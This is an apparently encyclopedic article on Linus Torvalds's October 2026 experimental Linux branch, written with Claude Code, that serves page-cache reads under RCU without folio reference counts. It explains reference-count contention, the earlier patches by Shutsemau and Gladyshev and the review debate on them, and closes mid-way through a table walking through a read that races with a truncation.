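# Linus Torvalds's Linux kernel patches written with Claude Code (October 2026)

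## What Torvalds published in October 2026

In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux in 1991 and still has the final say over its code, published eight experimental changes to the Linux kernel that he had made with Claude Code, an AI tool. A kernel is the core of an operating system and manages memory, processors, files and devices for all other programs. Linux is the kernel inside Android phones and a large share of the world's servers. The changes affect only how the kernel gives programs file data that is already in memory. They are meant to keep threads (strands of work that run at the same time) from slowing each other down when many read the same file. On Torvalds's laptop, the changes made eight threads together read about three times as fast.

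Torvalds put the work in his public repository, torvalds/linux.git, on a branch, which is a separate line of changes that need not be merged into the main one. The branch is named `noref-filemap-read-with-llm`, which means roughly "reading file memory without references, with a large language model". Its top commit (a recorded change with a date and an explanatory message) is titled "mm: read from the page cache without folio references" and dated October 10, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026). The "mm" stands for memory management. The series builds on Linux 7.3-rc6, a test version of the kernel that was then close to release, plus some fixes. Rudra (2026) pointed out in *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* that the commit message gives no target release for merging it.

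Claude Code is a coding assistant from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. A developer describes in ordinary language what to build or fix, and the tool reads the project's files, edits them and runs tests. In the commit message, Torvalds credits Claude Code with writing the code under his direction.

### From Prague to the headlines

Torvalds had just attended several conferences. On Friday, October 9, in a conversation with his old friend Dirk Hohndel at Open Source Summit Europe in Prague, he told the audience that he likes using AI. The commit is dated the next day, but he may well have begun the work earlier, since a commit's date only shows when its author recorded it.

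On Sunday, October 11, Torvalds released 7.3-rc7 six hours later than usual. In the announcement, which lacyc3 (2026) translated into Hungarian in *Megjelent a Linux 7.3-rc7*, he rules out any technical problem and blames himself. He says he was worn out, probably by the kernel maintainers' summit and the Linux Plumbers Conference, and had thought until dinner that it was Saturday. The rest covers self-tests, fixes for mounting filesystems and the plan to release 7.3 the following weekend. The announcement does not mention the new branch.

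Torvalds published the branch quietly, and reporters found it. Phoronix, a news site that closely follows kernel development, reported on it around the time of rc7. Rudra credited Phoronix as the source in an article for the site It's FOSS on Monday, October 12. Linuxiac published its article the same day, quoting the commit message at some length. The French site Clubic followed on October 13 and Tom's Hardware on October 16. Linux 7.3 was released on October 18.

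### How a change normally reaches Linux

Eight patches are very few for the Linux kernel. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* that Linux 7.3 took in 18,765 commits from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors. That is close to 300 commits a day over the nine-week release cycle. Nobody, including Torvalds, could read all of them carefully, so kernel developers have built a chain of delegation.

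A kernel change starts as a patch, a text that lists the lines to remove and add and explains why. If the change is too large to review at once, the developer splits it into a patch series, an ordered set of patches to be read and applied together. The developer then emails the patch or series to the people responsible for that part of the kernel and to the public mailing lists they use. *mm/filemap* (Shutsemau, 2025), for example, proposed a change to the same area of the kernel that Torvalds's branch touches. Shutsemau addressed it to seven developers, including Torvalds, and copied the lists for memory management, filesystems and the kernel as a whole. Anyone on those lists can object, ask for a rewrite or report that the patch broke their machine. Contested patches go through many versions, and plenty never get past review.

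If the discussion ends well, a maintainer (a developer who reviews and accepts changes for one part of the kernel) takes the patch into their own repository. Each maintainer periodically asks Torvalds to pull the accumulated changes into mainline, the official line of development from which he makes releases. Fixes for bugs found by AI review tools take the same route. People write those fixes and send them through the maintainers, and Torvalds pulls the result, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*.

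After each release, Torvalds opens a two-week merge window for new features and redesigns. He then closes it and publishes the first release candidate, "rc1", followed by another about every Sunday. During those weeks he takes mostly fixes. In *Linux 6.19-rc7*, Torvalds (2026) explained that rc7 would normally be the last candidate before the release, but that he was adding an eighth to that cycle because of the holidays. The whole cycle takes nine or ten weeks, which fits the five to six releases a year that Torvalds (2026) gives as his normal schedule in *Linux 7.0-rc1*.

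For Linux 7.3, OSTechNix lists rc1 on August 30, rc6 on October 4, rc7 on October 11 and the expected final version on October 18. The top commit of the branch dates from October 10, nearly six weeks after the merge window closed and eight days before the expected release. A change to how the kernel handles ordinary file reads did not belong in 7.3 at that stage, whoever wrote it. The next regular opening was the merge window for Linux 7.4, which had closed by November 8, when Torvalds (2026) announced the second release candidate in *Linux 7.4-rc2*.

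### What a branch in his repository means

Torvalds makes Linux releases from one branch of the repository, mainline, and commits on other branches don't affect it. Anyone can download the experimental branch, then compile and try a kernel from it. Distributions such as Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu, which package Linux for ordinary users, start from released kernels, so nobody received this code in a routine update.

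The layout of the kernel project's website helps explain why people thought the patches were already in Linux. The page for a commit shows the repository's name at the top, whichever branch the commit belongs to. Someone who follows a link from a news story therefore sees Torvalds's name as author and his repository as the location, just as they would for a change that is already in Linux.

Torvalds thought the experiment good enough to show in public. He also decides what goes into the mainline kernel, so his ideas start with an advantage over a stranger's. Nothing technical stops him from merging his own branch, but he gave it no release target, and according to Linuxiac, much of the commit message covers unresolved issues, including possible regressions (things that worked before and might stop working). Developers write this way when they want scrutiny rather than when they are announcing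 finished work.

Some headlines overstated this. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* is the clearest case, because "patch to the Linux kernel" suggests that the kernel now includes the patch. The article itself correctly refers to a "development branch". The word "first" is also doubtful, since Torvalds had already used AI in August to help fix a bug in an Intel graphics driver, as Rudra notes. The full headline also cites a "23x performance leap" in a synthetic test, far above the roughly threefold gain on Torvalds's laptop.

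The French headline of *Le créateur de Linux a utilisé Claude Code* (Golberg, 2026) says that Torvalds used Claude Code to modify "his own kernel" and calls this a small revolution. In Italy, Punto Informatico's headline, *Linus Torvalds usa Claude Code per ottimizzare Linux, la svolta*, calls his use of Claude Code to optimize Linux a turning point. A reader who saw only these headlines would think that Linux had become faster that week, but the summary of Golberg's article on Clubic states that nothing had been merged and that the gains come from a single test.

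The page-cache series had not been merged into the mainline kernel. Linuxiac warned at the time against confusing it with a finished optimization in mainline. *Linux 7.3 released* (Holwerda, 2026) reprints a list of the release's significant changes from LWN, the main news site for kernel developers, and the list doesn't mention the page-cache work. The omission is weak evidence by itself, since LWN's list ends with "and much more", but together with the timing it leaves little doubt.

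### Several programs reading one file

The commit title uses the terms "page cache" and "folio references", which are unfamiliar outside kernel development, but an everyday example can explain it. Suppose a photo viewer is displaying a photo on a laptop while a backup program copies it and a search tool scans it for its index.

Reading data from a disk takes far longer than reading it from memory. So when one of the three programs first requests the photo, the kernel reads it from the disk, keeps a copy in memory, and serves the other two from that copy. The page cache holds such copies of all files that programs have recently read or written. The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache* describes it as the primary way programs and the rest of the kernel interact with filesystems. A program can bypass it, and some databases do, but normal reads and writes go through it. Nearly every program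 on the machine depends on this code, so changes to it matter and a mistake would be serious.

The name "folio" comes from the page, the small fixed-size block into which the kernel divides memory, 4,096 bytes on common PCs. A folio is one page or a run of neighboring pages that the kernel treats as a single item, and the page cache manages its memory in folios. Grouping pages this way leaves the kernel fewer items to track. A four-megabyte photo fills about a thousand pages, but with 16 pages to a folio it needs only 64 folios.

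Memory eventually runs short, and the kernel then has to drop some folios and reuse the space. It must be careful not to give a folio's memory to another program while the viewer is still copying from it, or the viewer will copy whatever the other program has put there. The result could be a garbled stripe across the picture or, worse, a piece of someone's private document.

Linux guards against this with a reference count, a number attached to each folio that records how many users it currently has. The kernel must not free the folio while the count is above zero. As Shutsemau describes the current read procedure, the kernel looks up the folio, takes a reference by raising the count, and then checks that the folio still belongs to the file. The check is needed because another processor core could have removed the folio and reused it for a different file between the lookup and the raising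 of the count. After the check, the kernel copies the data to the program and lowers the count again.

In a slightly simplified version of the photo example, the cache's hold on a folio counts as one. The count rises to two when the viewer starts reading, three when the backup program does, and four when the search tool does. It falls back to one as they finish. If the kernel drops the folio while the viewer is still copying, the cache releases its hold, but the memory isn't freed until the viewer finishes and releases its own.

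This is safe, but each of the three programs has to write to memory twice just to read a photo, once to raise the count and once to lower it, and they all write to the same spot. That hardly matters for three programs, but when dozens of threads read the same small piece of a file millions of times a second, the counting can take longer than the reading.

RCU (read-copy-update) offers a way to do without it. The kernel has used this method for other purposes since 2002. Under RCU, readers do not record that they are using an object. Code that wants to free the object first removes it from the place where readers look it up, so that no new reader can find it, and then waits until every reader that was already active has finished. This wait is called a grace period. In the photo example, the viewer would start copying without changing any count. If the kernel dropped the folio at that moment,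 it would remove the folio from the page cache but leave its memory untouched until the grace period ended. A backup program that started later would not find the old folio, and the kernel would read the data from the disk again.

The drawback is that some memory sits idle. The kernel doesn't track which readers are using which folio, so it has to wait for all the RCU readers that were active at the time of removal, including those doing something unrelated.

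Torvalds had considered this use of RCU long before he had an AI tool to try it with. Wilcox (2023), in a reply on the kernel mailing list, quotes him suggesting that "maybe we should just bite the bullet" and free page-cache memory under RCU, so that the kernel would no longer need to take a reference for each read. But Matthew Wilcox, a kernel developer who works on the page cache, replied that for one other kind of access, the kernel would also have to delay freeing any memory that programs had ever mapped into their own address space. In the October 2026 branch, Torvalds tries to make the idea work for reads.

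## Why threads reading one file slow each other down, and earlier attempts to fix it

Kernel developers had been arguing about this slowdown since at least February 2024. By the time Torvalds published his branch, they had written at least four other patches to reduce it, and he had written or co-written three of them. All four were meant to speed up the same short piece of code, which runs every time a program reads data from the page cache.

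### The read path, step by step

That code is the read procedure from the photo example, which Shutsemau, in *[PATCH] mm/filemap*, divides into five steps:

1. Find the folio. Every file has an index, called an XArray, from positions in the file to folios in memory.
2. Take a reference. The function `folio_try_get()` raises the folio's reference count by one, unless the count is zero. Zero means that the kernel is freeing the folio or has already freed it, so the function fails and the kernel has to look again.
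3. Check that the folio still belongs to the file.
4. Copy the data to the program.
5. Drop the reference by lowering the count again.

Steps 2 and 5 change memory that all readers of the folio share. Both changes must be atomic, meaning that other processor cores can never see them half done. An ordinary addition loads the old value, adds one and stores the result. If two cores both load a 5, both store a 6, and the count is one too low. The kernel could then free the folio while a reader is still copying from it.

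The atomic operation is fast as long as one core does all the counting, but it slows down when several cores update the same count. Each core keeps copies of recently used memory in its own small, fast cache, in blocks called cache lines, which are 64 bytes on common PCs. Many cores can hold a copy of the same line while they only read it. Before a core can change the line, it must have the only valid copy, so the hardware invalidates all the others. The next core to change the count then has to fetch the line from the core that changed it last.

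When eight threads read the same folio, the cache line with the reference count moves between cores twice for every read, and the other cores wait for it. Developers call this movement "cache line bouncing" and the resulting slowdown "contention".

Pedro Falcato, a kernel developer at SUSE, measured the effect in March 2026 with a small program that only adds to one shared counter. On an AMD laptop, each addition took 2.76 nanoseconds with one thread, 42.1 with four, and 84.8 with eight. Eight threads together therefore completed an addition about every 10.6 nanoseconds, roughly a quarter of the rate of one thread alone. Falcato called the benchmark "extremely synthetic" and did not present it as a measure of page-cache speed, but it isolates the part of a read that slows down as threads are added.

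The benchmarks that Shutsemau ran on an unmodified kernel show the same thing for real file reads. In one test, 16 threads read a single-page, 4-kilobyte file. Reading one byte at a time, they reached 10.96 MiB (mebibytes, about a million bytes each) per second when they all used the same file, and 27.56 when each had its own. With 4,096-byte reads, the figures were 43,700 and 103,800. The two same-file results differ by a factor of about 4,000 in the amount of data, but both come to a little over 11 million reads per second. The counter limits how many reads the machine can do, and each read changes it twice, whether the read fetches one byte or a whole page.

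So 16-byte reads are slowed more than large ones. A program that reads a 4,096-byte page in one go changes the counter twice, but reading it 16 bytes at a time takes 256 reads and 512 changes. In much larger reads, the kernel spends most of its time copying, and the counting hardly matters. The 4,096-byte figures show that a single page is too small for this.

The slowdown also requires the threads to read the same folio at the same time. When the 16 threads read one byte at a time from a shared 1-megabyte file, they were only about 4% slower than with separate files, probably because their reads were spread over many folios, each with its own counter. The problem is therefore limited to many threads making small reads from the same part of one file.

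### The speculative references of 2008

Step 3 exists because of a decision kernel developers made in July 2008. In October 2025, Torvalds traced the decision to a commit titled "mm: speculative page references", the first in a series that let the kernel look up cached pages under RCU. RCU protects the lookup, but the kernel does not wait for a grace period before reusing a page's memory.

In the photo example, suppose the kernel has found the right folio for the photo viewer but has not yet taken a reference. Another core drops the folio from the cache, and the memory goes to a mail program. The count is above zero again, because the mail program's data has its own reference, so `folio_try_get()` succeeds. The kernel now holds a reference to the mail program's data instead of the photo. This does no harm, because the kernel hasn't copied anything yet. In step 3, the kernel checks the photo's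 index again, finds that the folio is no longer there, drops the reference and starts over.

Torvalds considers this more subtle than it looks. In much other kernel code that uses RCU, successfully taking a reference shows that the object still exists and ensures that it will stay. The page-cache code looks the same, but the kernel must check again after taking the reference before it can rely on the result. He preferred the function's original name, `page_cache_get_speculative()`, because it at least warned people. He was not convinced that everyone who calls `folio_try_get()` today knows about the need to check again, and named one function, `deferred_split_scan()`, that seemed to treat success as proof that the folio was valid.

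David Hildenbrand, another memory-management developer, replied that this function only handles memory that does not belong to a file, and has a "nasty NASTY interaction" with the freeing of folios. He added that the 2008 scheme is tolerable because, although the kernel may touch the reference count of a wrong folio, it reads the folio's contents only after it has checked that it has the right one and made sure the folio would not be freed. Much of the argument over Shutsemau's patch was about this difference between touching a folio's reference count and reading its contents.

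### A customer who reads 64 bytes at a time

Few programs have dozens of threads reading tiny pieces of one file, and for a while it was unclear whether anyone needed a fix. The question came up in February 2024, when the kernel developer Luis Chamberlain proposed a conference session on the limits of the page cache. Chamberlain (2024), in *[LSF/MM/BPF TOPIC] Measuring limits and enhancing buffered IO*, reported writing about 86 GiB per second when bypassing the cache and about 7 when using it. Torvalds answered that if people needed "completely unrealistic loads" to find the limit, the page cache was doing well. Matthew Wilcox replied that such loads are sometimes "a good proxy for problems that customers hit".

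Wilcox had an example, though it concerned reads. According to Edge (2024), in *Measuring and improving buffered I/O*, Wilcox reported a problem with random 64-byte reads, and Torvalds wrote a patch for it. Kent Overstreet, a filesystem developer, tried the patch and saw a gain of around 25%. That number is doubtful because Overstreet had measured 4-kilobyte reads, and Wilcox (2024) objected that the patch only takes effect for reads of 128 bytes or less.

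At the conference, the filesystem developer Ted Ts'o said he knew of no real application that needed 64-byte random reads, and asked whether the work was worth doing without a customer. Edge reported that Wilcox said there was a large one. In a comment under the article, Wilcox corrected this, saying that the customer was neither his nor large, but that the workload was real and the customer did notice the overhead of raising and lowering the reference count. The machines were x86 PCs or servers with 4-kilobyte pages. Wilcox added that contention would be worse with the 64-kilobyte pages that some other processors use, presumably because more of a file then shares one counter.

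One small customer is weak evidence for changing code that nearly every program depends on, and Torvalds did not want to take his 2024 patch further. Chamberlain was still testing the patch for crashes at the time of the conference.

The same discussion touched on freeing page-cache memory under RCU, an idea Wilcox had quoted from Torvalds the year before. One participant had "thought about and rejected" it because file data and programs' own data fill most of a computer's memory, and it felt too risky to have so much of it waiting for reuse. Overstreet (2024) thought the risk manageable, though the kernel would need a way to speed up RCU when memory runs short, and probably a running count of how much memory was waiting.

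### Shutsemau's fast short reads

On October 17, 2025, Kiryl Shutsemau posted a patch that lets small reads skip the reference count. These reads copy the data first and then check whether the copy is valid. The patch lists Torvalds as co-developer.

To make that possible, the patch gives each file a sequence counter, a number that changes every time the kernel removes a folio from that file's part of the page cache. For a read of up to 1,024 bytes, the kernel notes the number, finds the folio, and copies the data into a small buffer on the stack, the running function's scratch memory. Then it checks the number again. If the number is the same, no folio has left the file's cache in the meantime, so the data is good and the kernel passes it on to the program. Otherwise, the kernel discards the copy and repeats the read the old way, by taking a reference. Readers never write to the counter,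 so every core can keep its own copy of the cache line that holds it.

This worked well in Shutsemau's tests. With 16 threads reading 256 bytes at a time from the same 4-kilobyte file, throughput rose from 2,798 to 7,641 MiB per second. Threads with separate files reached 7,654, so sharing a file now made almost no difference. Reading separate files also became about 9% faster, since even an uncontended atomic operation takes time. Compiling a kernel, a more ordinary job, took 60.6 seconds instead of 61.3. Reads of 4,096 bytes don't fit in the buffer and gained little.

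The buffer size was a compromise. Kernel stacks are small, and an automatic test warned that the new function used 1,096 bytes, over the limit of 1,024. Torvalds suggested a 768-byte buffer. Shutsemau was reluctant because a new size would invalidate the benchmarks, which "took time."

Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory management, asked whether the kernel could skip the buffer and copy the data straight to the program. Torvalds answered, "Sadly, no." He had apparently tried it, since he wrote that everything boots and looks beautiful that way, "ask me how I know". But it is wrong, because the kernel learns only after copying the data whether it should have, and by then the program has it.

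Torvalds saw two ways for this to go wrong. One is that somebody shortens the file in the middle of the read, so the kernel reports fewer bytes than it has written into the program's buffer. This would matter to hardly any program, but one that uses the buffer as a ring could lose older data it still needed. The other is that the kernel frees the folio during the copy and reuses it for secret data. The program could then see that data, even if the kernel overwrote it a microsecond later. Torvalds called this second problem "fatal" and said it could be solved only if the kernel always used RCU to delay the release of page-cache memory, which it did not. The October 2025 patch needed its buffer because the kernel lacked this delay, which Torvalds built a year later.

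### Why other developers objected

The buffer keeps wrong data away from programs. It does not help if the read itself is dangerous, and Falcato found a case where it is. The kernel normally maps nearly all of the machine's memory into its own address space, in what developers call the direct map, so that it can read any page at any time. But a program can ask for secret memory, which the kernel removes from the direct map to avoid reading it by accident.

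Suppose a fast reader finds a folio, another core frees it, and a third core gives the memory to a program that requested secret memory. The reader then tries to copy from an address that is no longer mapped. Torvalds first replied that the sequence counter catches this, and that any garbage stays in the temporary buffer. Falcato explained that the kernel never reaches the second check of the counter, "because we, uhh, faulted", so garbage was not the issue. Shutsemau agreed and pointed to an existing copying function that can recover from such faults.

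Hildenbrand listed more problems. Without a reference, the folio can be split, merged or replaced while the kernel is working out where in it the data lies, so the kernel could end up with a nonsense address. That address might point at a device's control registers, where reading can have side effects, or at memory that the hardware has marked as broken. In a virtual machine, it might point at memory that the guest has given back to the host. Hildenbrand first thought the kernel could check the page for some of these conditions before reading. Shutsemau pointed out that this doesn't work either, because without a reference the page can change between the check and the read. He wrote that "we are screwed" if a read has side effects that the kernel can't suppress.

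Hugh Dickins, a memory-management developer at Google, noticed that the sequence counter misses page migration, in which the kernel moves a page's contents to a different place in memory, for example to make room for a large block. Migration doesn't call the function that changes the counter. It freezes the reference count to keep other code away from the page, but the new fast path doesn't check the reference count. Migration would therefore need its own change to the counter, and someone would have to check all other code that freezes reference counts.

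Dave Chinner, who works on the XFS filesystem, raised a different problem. Programs can punch a hole in a file, which turns part of it into zeros. If the hole covers only part of a folio, the kernel zeroes that part and leaves the folio in the cache, so the counter doesn't change and a reader may get a mixture of old data and zeros. Torvalds replied that ordinary reads have always had this problem. Chinner answered, "Reading corrupt data faster is still reading corrupt data", and wrote that a reader is supposed to see either the old data or the new, never a mix. Torvalds called the documentation of this guarantee "just a bedtime story". Jan Kara, a filesystem developer at SUSE, confirmed that readers on the widely used ext4 filesystem can already get such mixtures, and did not think the patch would change that. Torvalds therefore seems to be right that the patch does not introduce the problem.

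Chinner's broader complaint was that buffered reads already interact with truncation, hole punching and much else, and the patch would add another set of races for everybody to keep in mind, for a "niche workload". This was harder to answer by changing the code. Dickins agreed, and said Chinner had put it better than he could.

Torvalds answered Dickins on October 27. He was surprised that people found the patch scary, since `folio_try_get()` does "*much* more scary things" and they had got used to it. He also disagreed that a threefold improvement was niche when the case was "known to be an issue for at least one real-world customer". But he was "certainly not going to push that patch very hard".

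The comparison with `folio_try_get()` is only partly convincing. Both schemes act on a folio that may already be in use for something else. But the old code only touches the reference count, which is in the kernel's own metadata and always accessible, while Shutsemau's patch reads the folio's contents, which may be unreadable or dangerous to read. Hildenbrand had pointed out a few days earlier that existing code that speculatively accesses freed pages backs off and never reads their contents.

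In the same message, Torvalds wondered whether the kernel should use RCU to delay freeing page-cache memory after all. The suggestion was not new. He saw it mainly as a way to make `folio_try_get()` safer, and did not think Shutsemau's patch was a reason to do it. Hildenbrand, who was skeptical of reads without a reference, thought it was the better answer to both problems. He said he would "sleep better at night" if the kernel could guarantee that nobody had reused the folio during the read, and he asked to postpone the optimization until folios were freed under RCU.

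Nobody wrote the RCU version at that time, and Shutsemau's patch stalled. By the end of February 2026, Morton was calling it "ill-fated".

### Gladyshev's cheaper counter

Ilya Gladyshev tried a less ambitious approach, which was to keep the reference count and make it faster to raise. He posted a first version as a request for comments on December 19, 2025. Shutsemau wrote in January that he generally liked the idea, but wanted to hear from people "who actually understand serialization".

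The patch addresses a problem in step 2. `folio_try_get()` must raise the count only if it isn't zero, and processors have no single instruction for that. The kernel therefore reads the count, works out the new value, and uses compare-and-swap, which stores the new value only if the count still equals the value the kernel read. If another core has changed the count, the kernel has to try again. The more threads there are, the more attempts fail, and even a failed attempt moves the cache line.

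Gladyshev marks a dead folio by setting the top bit of its counter, instead of using a count of zero. He first called this bit "locked" and later "frozen". The kernel can then add one, which never needs a retry, and check the bit in the result. If the bit is set, the folio is dead and the attempt to take a reference has failed. The extra one is harmless because it changes only the lower bits, and the kernel resets the counter if it grows dangerously large.

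The benchmark results in Gladyshev's *[PATCH 0/1] mm* from February 2026 date back to the first version of the patch. They come from threads that read the same 64 bytes over and over. One test machine had two Intel Xeon processors with 12 cores each, the other two AMD EPYC processors with 96 cores each. These are some of the results, in reads per second for all threads together:

| Machine | Threads | Before | After | Gain |
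|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon | 1 | 1,343,381 | 1,344,401 | 0.1% |
| Xeon | 12 | 6,484,445 | 8,137,706 | 25.5% |
| Xeon | 14 | 3,145,860 | 4,247,391 | 35.0% |
| Xeon | 24 | 2,325,998 | 4,529,737 | 94.7% |
| EPYC | 1 | 1,077,276 | 1,081,653 | 0.4% |
| EPYC | 5 | 4,286,838 | 4,682,513 | 9.2% |
| EPYC | 10 | 1,698,095 | 1,902,753 | 12.1% |
| EPYC | 353 | 771,288 | 1,347,165 | 74.7% |

The gains grow with the number of threads, but the "before" and "after" columns are more informative than the percentages. Without the patch, the Xeon result falls by half between 12 and 14 threads, when the work spreads to the second processor and the cache line has to travel between two chips. The EPYC result drops just as sharply between 5 and 10 threads, probably because its cores sit in groups of eight that share a cache. With the patch, 353 threads on the EPYC together do only a quarter more reads than one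 thread alone. The patch gets more work done per cache-line transfer but doesn't eliminate the transfers.

Morton liked that the approach was "far simpler" than Shutsemau's. Torvalds noted that it was completely different, since it removes no atomic operations and adds some elsewhere. He suspected that most of the gain came from skipping the initial read. That read fetches the cache line in a shared state, and the compare-and-swap right after it has to fetch the line again for exclusive use.

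If so, skipping the read would be an easier fix. On February 28 he posted a patch, described as "ENTIRELY UNTESTED", that does this by assuming the count is one. If the count is different, the core has to try once more, but by then it already has the cache line to itself.

Falcato tested the guess on his laptop with the same kind of small program as before. With one thread, it was slightly faster than the existing method, at 2.95 nanoseconds against 3.12. With 16 threads, it was slower, at 789 nanoseconds against 679, while a plain addition of the kind Gladyshev uses took 226. Falcato explains that if the cache line is busy, other threads hold references, so the count isn't one and the guess is wrong just when speed matters. Results from a second machine with 160 Intel cores were noisier but mostly similar. Falcato also said that neither approach "scales in any way".

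After seeing the numbers, Torvalds wrote that he had been overly optimistic and added, "Maybe that 'locked' flag is the best we can do." On March 4, after thinking it over for some days, he gave the series his Acked-by, a kernel developer's formal approval of a patch. He asked for better function names and for proof that nothing ever clears the new bit on a freed folio before the next allocation, since clearing it then might cause the kernel to free the same page twice.

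### The race that an AI reviewer found

Three more versions followed between April and early June, correcting mistakes such as an inverted check. When the fourth version arrived on June 8, Morton praised the numbers and passed on comments from Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews kernel patches. One of the comments was about a race that no human reviewer had mentioned.

It comes from the new way of freeing a page. Where zero used to mean dead, the kernel now lowers the count to zero and then, in a separate operation, swaps the zero for the frozen bit. Hildenbrand described a page between these two operations as "staged for freeing". Another thread can still take a reference and call the whole thing off. Gladyshev laid out how that could go wrong with three threads:

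1. Thread A drops the last reference to a page and the count goes to zero. Before A can set the frozen bit, something interrupts it, such as a "very bad hypervisor" that stops the whole virtual processor.
2. Thread B takes a reference to the same page, drops it again, sets the frozen bit and frees the page.
3. Thread C receives the page for a different purpose, uses it and drops its own reference, so the count is zero once more.
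4. Thread A wakes up, finds a zero as expected, and sets the frozen bit. It then cleans up the page as if it were still what it was in step 1.

Programmers call this an ABA problem. A value changes and then changes back, so a thread that checks only the value can't tell that anything happened. Gladyshev thought the case unrealistic, because thread A would have to sleep while the memory was freed and reallocated. But he couldn't prove it impossible, and feared that the patch had "a major (but unrealistic) flaw".

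Torvalds answered that reaching zero has no consequences by itself. Every thread that reads a zero tries to set the frozen bit, but only one can succeed, and that one does the cleanup. Gladyshev replied that this was the difficulty, since the zero that A read and the zero that A replaces "can be different zeros". Torvalds then argued that the reuse doesn't matter as long as the cleanup is based on what the page is now. Thread A must decide how to dispose of the page only after setting the bit and checking the page. It will then handle C's data correctly, and it doesn't matter which thread does the work. He thought the kernel already behaved this way but that it was "worth making explicit".

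Others were less sure. Wilcox doubted that B could get a valid reference, because the kernel removes a page from view before it drops the last reference, though he acknowledged that the code might need extra memory barriers to guarantee that order. Hildenbrand found a place where the kernel does decide in advance, because the usual function for dropping a folio reference then treats the page as a folio, even if it has since become something else. As far as he could tell, the existing kernel could already run into that problem. The AI tool had found a real weakness in the reasoning behind the patch, though perhaps not a bug that anyone would ever hit, and it took some of the most experienced people in the field to work out why it might be harmless.

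Gladyshev, in *[PATCH v5 0/2] mm*, posted a fifth version on June 26 with several fixes and "no changes to the core idea". Morton reported the same day that the AI review had produced more comments. On June 27 Mike Rapoport, another memory-management developer, wrote that the patches made the kernel's self-test for handling broken memory fail. Torvalds had approved the series in principle, but it was still not ready to merge at the end of June.

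## How the patches read cached data without a reference

Shutsemau's patch skipped the reference count for very small reads and checked the result afterwards, and Gladyshev's reduced the overhead of raising the count. In the October 2026 branch, Torvalds instead changed when the kernel makes memory available for reuse. If the kernel never reuses a folio's memory while a thread may still be copying from it, readers don't need to raise the count.

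Antipov (2026) reports in *Линус Торвальдс доверил ядро Linux нейросети. Результат удивил даже скептиков*, on the Russian security site SecurityLab, that Torvalds uses RCU to delay the reuse. According to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс экспериментирует с генерацией изменений к ядру через AI* (2026), the patches need no separate locks or intermediate buffer, so the data goes straight from the cache to the program.

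### The new read path

For the photo viewer, a read that finds everything in memory now comes down to this:

1. Enter an RCU section, the stretch of code in which RCU protects a reader.
2. Find the folio in the file's index.
3. Copy the data to the viewer.
4. Leave the RCU section.

The kernel no longer raises the reference count before the copy or lowers it afterwards. Entering and leaving an RCU section changes nothing that other cores use. In some kernel configurations it takes no instructions, and in others the thread increments its own counter. Eight cores can therefore read the same folio at the same time, each with its own copy of the cache line that describes the folio.

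The new path works best when nearly every thread uses it, because a folio's flags and its reference count normally sit in the same 64-byte record. Each time a thread takes a reference to the folio, it pulls the cache line away from all the other cores, including those that only read the flags.

The old code also makes two checks that have little to do with the reference count, and the new path almost certainly needs both. The first is whether the data has arrived. The kernel adds a new folio to the index before filling it from disk, so a reader that skipped this check could copy whatever the memory held before. The second is the length of the file. A 10-byte file occupies a whole page in the cache, but a program that requests 16 bytes should get only 10. Neither Antipov nor the other reporters who covered the commit explain where the new code makes these checks.

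The old code also checks that the folio still belongs to the file, to guard against reused memory. The delay makes this check unnecessary for that purpose. Antipov notes that the series prevents early reuse instead of verifying data the kernel has already copied.

### Why the copy is safe

If the kernel reused a folio in the middle of a copy, it could garble the photo, leak someone else's data or crash, as in Falcato's secret-memory case. The argument that none of this can happen rests on five premises:

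1. The reader finds the folio and copies from it within a single RCU section.
2. The kernel removes a folio from the file's index before it gives up the cache's hold on it. From then on, no new reader can find the folio there.
3. The kernel starts waiting for a grace period only after the removal.
4. The grace period lasts until every RCU section that was already running has ended.
5. Until then, nobody overwrites the folio with other data or makes its memory inaccessible.

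A reader that has the folio must have found it before the removal, so its RCU section was already running when the grace period began. The kernel waits for that section to finish. Readers that start later may still be running when the grace period ends, but they can't have the folio.

The argument fails if the kernel starts the wait before removing the folio. The wait covers only earlier readers, so a reader that arrived between the two steps could find the folio and still be copying from it when the wait ended and the kernel released the memory.

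Existing kernel code already follows the right order. In *Linux kernel mirror (for testing)*, the function `page_cache_delete()` replaces the folio's entry in the index and then clears the folio's own link to the file. The caller must have locked the folio first, so two threads can't remove it at once. When Wilcox described the same order in June, he could only "hope" that the code had enough memory barriers, the instructions that make other cores see two changes in the right order. An RCU grace period includes such barriers, so a design that waits for one is less likely to lack them.

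The fifth premise is the hardest to verify because it covers all the code that handles a folio as it is being freed. Some kernels wipe memory when they free it, and debugging versions may fill it with a test pattern or unmap it. These operations must also wait until the grace period ends.

A folio can also move from one file's cache to another's without the kernel freeing it. This can happen when a program uses the `splice` system call to move file data through a pipe to FUSE, which lets ordinary programs provide filesystems. Delayed freeing doesn't protect a reader in that case, because writes to the new file can change the data immediately. Antipov says the series changes how some data-transfer mechanisms behave, but does not name them. Torvalds may have had to restrict this kind of transfer.

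The kernel must also identify which memory needs the delay. Rudra describes the delay as applying to memory that leaves the page cache. Programs' own working memory doesn't need it for this purpose, because no reader can reach that memory through a file's index. But `page_cache_delete()` clears the folio's link to its file, so the kernel can't use that link to tell where the folio came from when the last reference is dropped. It needs some other mark, or it has to delay more memory than necessary. The published accounts don't make clear which of these Torvalds chose.

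### A read during a truncation

To see what the delay does, suppose a photo's first page is in the cache as one folio, with a reference count of one, held by the cache. Thread A is reading the first 16 bytes. When it is halfway through, thread B truncates the file to zero length, and just then thread C, in a mail program, needs a page of memory.

The naive scheme in the table drops the reference count from the read path and changes nothing else.

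| Event | Old scheme | Naive scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds the folio | A raises the count from 1 to 2 and checks the index again | The count stays at 1 | A is in an RCU section, and the count stays at 1 |
| A copies 8 bytes | A gets photo data | A gets photo data | A gets photo data |
| B truncates the file | The folio leaves the index, and the count falls to 1 | The folio leaves the index, the count falls to 0, and the kernel frees the memory | The folio leaves the index, the count falls to 0, and the memory starts to wait |
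| C asks for memory | C gets another page | C gets this page and writes an email into it | C gets another page |
| A copies the other 8 bytes | A gets photo data | A gets part of the email | A gets photo data |
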